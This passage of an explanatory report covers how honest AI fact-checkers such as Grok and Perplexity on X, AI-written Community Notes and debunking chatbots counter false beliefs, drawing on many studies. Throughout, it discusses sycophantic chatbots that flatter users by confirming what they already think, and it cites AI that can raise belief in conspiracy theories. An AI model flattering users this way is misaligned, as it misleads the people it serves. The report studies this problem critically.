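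Success is also partly built into the equations. Because the teachers never stop moving, even a few teachers' pull grows without limit and must eventually outweigh any chatbot's. The model therefore gives a recovery time rather than a minimum share of teachers. The table estimates when teachers begin to outweigh chatbots for an undecided user, using the paper's averaged equation and the settings of these simulations. The units of time are arbitrary.

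| Teachers | Time needed | How sure the teachers are by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, best connected | 9 | 90% |
| 1%, best connected | 23 | 99.3% |
| 5%, placed at random | 48 | 99.995% |
| 1%, placed at random | 248 | Odds of more than 10²¹ to 1 |

No calibrated teacher could be as sure as the last row requires. An honest source can only be as confident as the evidence warrants, so a minimum share of teachers is needed again. If teachers stop at 99% confidence, the same equation implies that they must make up about 1.2% of the population when they are its best-connected members and about 11% when their positions are random.

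Recovery also may not last if the teachers leave. With these settings and no teachers, ordinary users have only one resting point, which is on the delusional side, and the chatbots would pull everyone back to it.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked how to spend a limited budget, which they define as the teachers' share of all connections multiplied by their speed, so doubling either one uses the same amount. They found that a few fast, very well-connected teachers bring recovery sooner than many slow ones. Their proof assumes the teachers start out more deluded than the average user is at the tipping point. Such teachers pull people the wrong way at first, so it helps if they are few and learn quickly.

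If teachers start closer to reality than that, the formula's result reverses, and many slow teachers do better than a few fast ones. An honest AI system that already knows the answer starts this close. For AI, the result therefore supports spreading honest systems widely more than concentrating them, at least when the budget works as the paper assumes.

The formula for recovery time matched simulations on several types of network, but it failed when social influence was very weak and on a network made of tightly knit groups, where friends of friends tend to know each other. Many real communities are tightly knit, and people may discuss their chatbot conversations with hardly anyone, so the formula could be misleading where delusions are most likely to persist.

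The teachers in this model are people many others know and listen to. An assistant with millions of users also has many connections, but only to its users. It can reach other people through them, and judging by the model, their position in the social network probably matters more than their number. A doctor, journalist or schoolteacher who relies on an honest assistant could pass its corrections on to hundreds of people who have never used it.

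## What AI fact-checkers achieve in use

On X (formerly Twitter), anyone can tag the AI assistant Grok in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly, usually within minutes. The AI search company Perplexity has run a similar bot there. These bots are the closest thing to a real test of what a small share of honest AI systems can do, because they produce a tiny part of what people read on X and many users turn to them to check the rest. They also make mistakes, and Grok's political associations affect who believes it.

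### Who asks, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which both bots were more likely to rate as inaccurate.

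Most people who ask Grok questions on X seem to do so only occasionally. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months there and found that 76.8% of users appeared only once. That share is probably too high, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies and would have missed many repeat requests. They classed 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something, and twice that share as general requests for information.

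People doubt true posts about as often as false ones. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 fact-checking requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Half of an honest tool's work may therefore be confirming things that people were wrong to doubt.

The usual request to Grok, a bare "is this true?", also gives it little opportunity to flatter, because the question doesn't reveal which answer the user would like. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel, by contrast, usually makes it obvious whose side they are on. Not all requests to Grok are so neutral. Wack and Warren used a Claude model to classify requests, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok only to mock the person who wrote the post.

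### How accurate the answers are

Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6% of those posts, one bot called the post true and the other called it false.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Because the fact-checkers often disagreed about these posts, even an excellent tool would have scored far below 100%. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly rather than through X agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

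The paper's September 2026 revision narrows the gap. According to Wack and Warren, it counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts. On those posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure, asking Grok about posts that fact-checkers find hard is about as good as asking one more fact-checker.

Grok and Perplexity agree more often when both give a clear answer. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts. Among the claims it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users could not easily check them.

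Good evidence improves accuracy far more than clever reasoning does. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to pick the correct label from six, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and every label counts equally.

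Without help, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. When the researchers gave the models the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

However, the most relevant summary would usually be the one about the claim being checked. The test therefore shows that models can find and apply a verdict that people have already reached, which helps with old rumours but not new ones. The six labels also make the low scores look worse than they are, since a model that answers "False" instead of "Mostly False" gets no credit.

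Chatbots still have difficulty checking new claims. Since February 2026, the British charity Full Fact has put claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing articles about those claims, when there is less evidence for the models to find. Some models wrongly identified footage as coming from Iran or Israel, and one accepted a fake council poster as official. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time in January. That audit used only ten claims, all false and already spreading online, so it does not measure how often chatbots are wrong in general.

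### Who believes the answers

An early experiment suggested that AI fact-checks might not help people at all. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. According to PsyPost, each participant saw 40 headlines, half of them true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdicts, another could choose whether to see them, a third saw human fact-checks, and a control group saw no fact-checks.

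ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines but labelled only 15% of the true ones as true. Its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas the human fact-checks did. People also lost trust in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false.

More accurate tools have since produced better results. In an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) also reports large effects, using chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One chatbot had left-leaning news sources and instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and another had right-leaning sources and instructions. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible,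 and they labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly.

In the first of two studies, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed four with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated them again. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 points and raised trust in false ones by 0.45.

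These averages give a rough idea of how accurate a fact-checker has to be. The table combines them for three levels of accuracy, assuming that the checker always gives a verdict and that people respond to it the same way regardless of how often it is right.

| Share of verdicts that are correct | Average change in trust in true headlines | Average change in trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
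| 90% | +0.74 | −0.66 |
| 75% | +0.46 | −0.47 |
| 60% | +0.17 | −0.29 |

A tool that is right 60% of the time still does some good on average, but much less than one that is right 90% of the time. The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change could come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected. It also measured trust only immediately afterwards, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

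People lowered their trust in false headlines by similar amounts whether or not they shared the chatbot's politics. Political differences mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side. A chatbot that seemed politically distant from the participant raised trust in these headlines less than a more moderate one did.

Renault and colleagues found a stronger political effect. When they told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it. Naming Perplexity did not have this effect.

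The Grok name may explain the difference between the two studies. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment saw which newspapers each chatbot relied on, but the chatbots were new to them and had no famous owner. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, and many Americans already have an opinion of him. A label that only mentions AI seems to do little harm. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still worked when readers knew AI had been involved.

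### Notes that both sides have to find helpful

X has another system, Community Notes, that doesn't depend on the reputation of a single fact-checker. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If raters who normally disagree find a note helpful, X shows the note to everyone who sees the post.

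X's software works out who normally disagrees from their past ratings. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

*m* + *r* + *n* + *f* × *g*.

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *r* is how generous this rater usually is, and *n* is how helpful the note is to people in general. *f* is the rater's viewpoint, which closely matches their politics, and *g* is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and X shows notes whose *n* is high enough.

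Suppose 90 left-leaning people and ten right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note is helpful to 95% of the left-leaning raters but only 25% of the right-leaning ones, or 88% of all raters. The second is helpful to 75% of each group. A simple vote would rank the first note higher. The formula instead attributes most of that note's popularity to its political slant and estimates that 60% of a balanced audience would find it helpful, so the second note ranks higher.

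This rewards something quite different from what a thumbs-up in a private chat rewards. An assistant can please each user separately by telling them what they already think, but everyone reads the same note, so a note that flatters one side loses the support it needs from the other.

The system still rewards approval, so it would show a false note that both sides liked and withhold a true note that one side rejected. But the notes it shows have been accurate where researchers have checked. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Political notes may be less reliable, because they more often lack an agreed authority to check against.

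The bigger weakness is that most notes never appear, or appear too late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. If other engagement falls by the same proportion, a note that appears this late prevents only about 10% to 15% of a post's engagement.

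X also never displays notes that confirm a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 of these on the posts in Wack and Warren's data, and only other contributors saw them. Community Notes therefore cannot reassure someone who wrongly doubts a true post, as Grok can.

### AI systems that write notes

Since September 2025, AI systems have also written Community Notes, though people still decide which ones appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. For each post, it searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a note was needed, and if so wrote one. It rejected 29% of the posts it considered because they did not seem misleading, and another 7% because it lacked evidence.

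The AI wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI's notes roughly 10 percentage points higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Raters more often praised the AI's sources and less often called its notes biased. They also more often called its notes unnecessary, partly because the AI sometimes took jokes literally. They were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect.

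X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which makes a note less likely to be displayed. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found the opposite pattern across the whole site. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The comparison is unfair to the humans because about 18% of their notes confirmed that a post was accurate, and X never displays such notes. Without those, the human rate is about 11%. AI writers also work from a list of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

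Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the company's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. One of its models learned to write notes from data on what contributors had found helpful. This is also training on approval, but the approval comes from people who disagree with each other, so the training rewards taking sides less. A chat assistant could learn from similar ratings if its provider showed the same answers to people with opposing views, though this would be harder with questions about someone's private life.

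Rater review doesn't fully prevent false notes from spreading. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

### Whether AI checks replace human ones

An AI fact-checker adds less than it seems to if people stop checking things themselves. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on what happened to Community Notes after Grok arrived on X. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, there were significantly fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than they estimated.

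Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in the number of notes, but they do not claim that Grok caused it. Three months is a short period for predicting a trend, and other things may have changed at the same time. Participation continued to weaken in 2025. Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% that year, although it grew among those writing in Japanese.

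Bobek and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that Grok directly replaces Community Notes. If it did, posts that prompted many questions to Grok should have received fewer notes than similar posts that prompted only one. The researchers found no significant link between the number of questions and whether a post later received a helpful note. People could still have lost interest in Community Notes generally, which this comparison would not detect.

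AI note writers have clearly increased the number of notes shown on X. The site displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a visible note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But it could also mean that some volunteers have given up because the AI usually writes a note before they do.

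R Street found that people wrote a fairly stable 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, which suggests that AI displaced little human writing. X's later figures suggest it displaced more. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of visible notes in September, all other writers combined produced about 11% fewer than people alone had a year earlier. Some of those other writers were also AI systems, so the fall in visible human notes was probably larger. X's readers still gained overall, because the AI added far more notes than were lost from human writers.

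The gain could shrink if people stop doing the work that AI relies on. AI notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the tests with PolitiFact's articles showed how much models depend on such sources. X also relies on human volunteers, not AI, to rate the notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warned that AI writers and tools such as Grok might affect people's willingness to contribute. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines a process X is testing, in which an AI system drafts a note and human contributors then help improve it.

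Relying on a few AI writers also makes the same mistake more likely to appear in many places. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. The Community Writer uses Grok models, so a user who asks Grok about a post and then sees a note under it may be reading two answers from nearly the same source.

### How long a correction lasts

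A one-line verdict may not be enough for someone who has believed a falsehood for years. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested longer conversations with about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant told GPT-4 Turbo about the theory and why they believed it, and the model argued against it as instructed. After three rounds of conversation, participants' belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still that much lower two months later.

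Rand thinks this worked because the AI could find a lot of relevant evidence and explain it clearly. In an interview published by To Vima, he gives the example of people who believe that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job because burning jet fuel can't melt steel beams. The AI can reply that the beams didn't have to melt, since steel loses about half its strength at 1,100°F, and the fires were that hot for an hour or more. This answers the person's reason for believing the theory, which a label such as "false" does not.

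These results are much more encouraging than the earlier calculations for naive users, probably because a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, and a good explanation can remove one of them entirely.

However, the same skill can spread false beliefs. He and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 study in which AI was as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. The 2024 experiments showed that people hadn't simply forgotten what they had learned after two months, but they did not test whether a correction survives if the person returns to an assistant that keeps confirming the old belief.

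### Reaching people who have no doubts

The participants in those conversations had agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, someone who is sure of a conspiracy theory has little reason to start a conversation with a tool that will argue against it. The requests on X have the same problem, because people mostly ask Grok about other people's posts, while a sycophantic assistant confirms what the user already thinks. Someone could check posts every day and never ask about their own mistaken beliefs.

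Grok's answers also reach few people besides the person who asked. Bobek and colleagues found that the typical reply had only 44 views and no likes or shares. It appears deep in a conversation, where most readers of the original post never look. Community Notes solves this problem by showing a correction to everyone who sees the post. But X displayed notes on only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's data, even though each post had been questioned by at least one person. Half of those notes appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute.

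| | Grok's replies | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a correction | Mostly the person who asked | Everyone who sees the post after the note appears |
| Speed | About a minute after the question | Typically hours after the first question |
| Can it confirm a true post? | Yes | No |
| Who approves the answer | Nobody | Volunteers with differing views |

When people can choose a fact-checker, many prefer one from their own side. In the second study by He and colleagues, 293 people picked one of the two chatbots after seeing each one's news sources. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. This did little harm in the experiment, because both chatbots were usually right and both had to consult independent fact-checkers where they could. It would do more harm if one side's preferred checker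 were much less accurate, because its users would believe many of its wrong verdicts.

On X, Republicans favour Grok and Democrats favour Perplexity, and the two sometimes give opposite answers about the same post, so a fact-check could leave each group more confident that the other is wrong. Some people will also reject a correct answer because it comes from a checker like Grok. Hiding the checker's name might make people judge its answers more fairly, but it would also stop them from learning which checker is reliable, and they need to know that for a few honest answers to outweigh many flattering ones.
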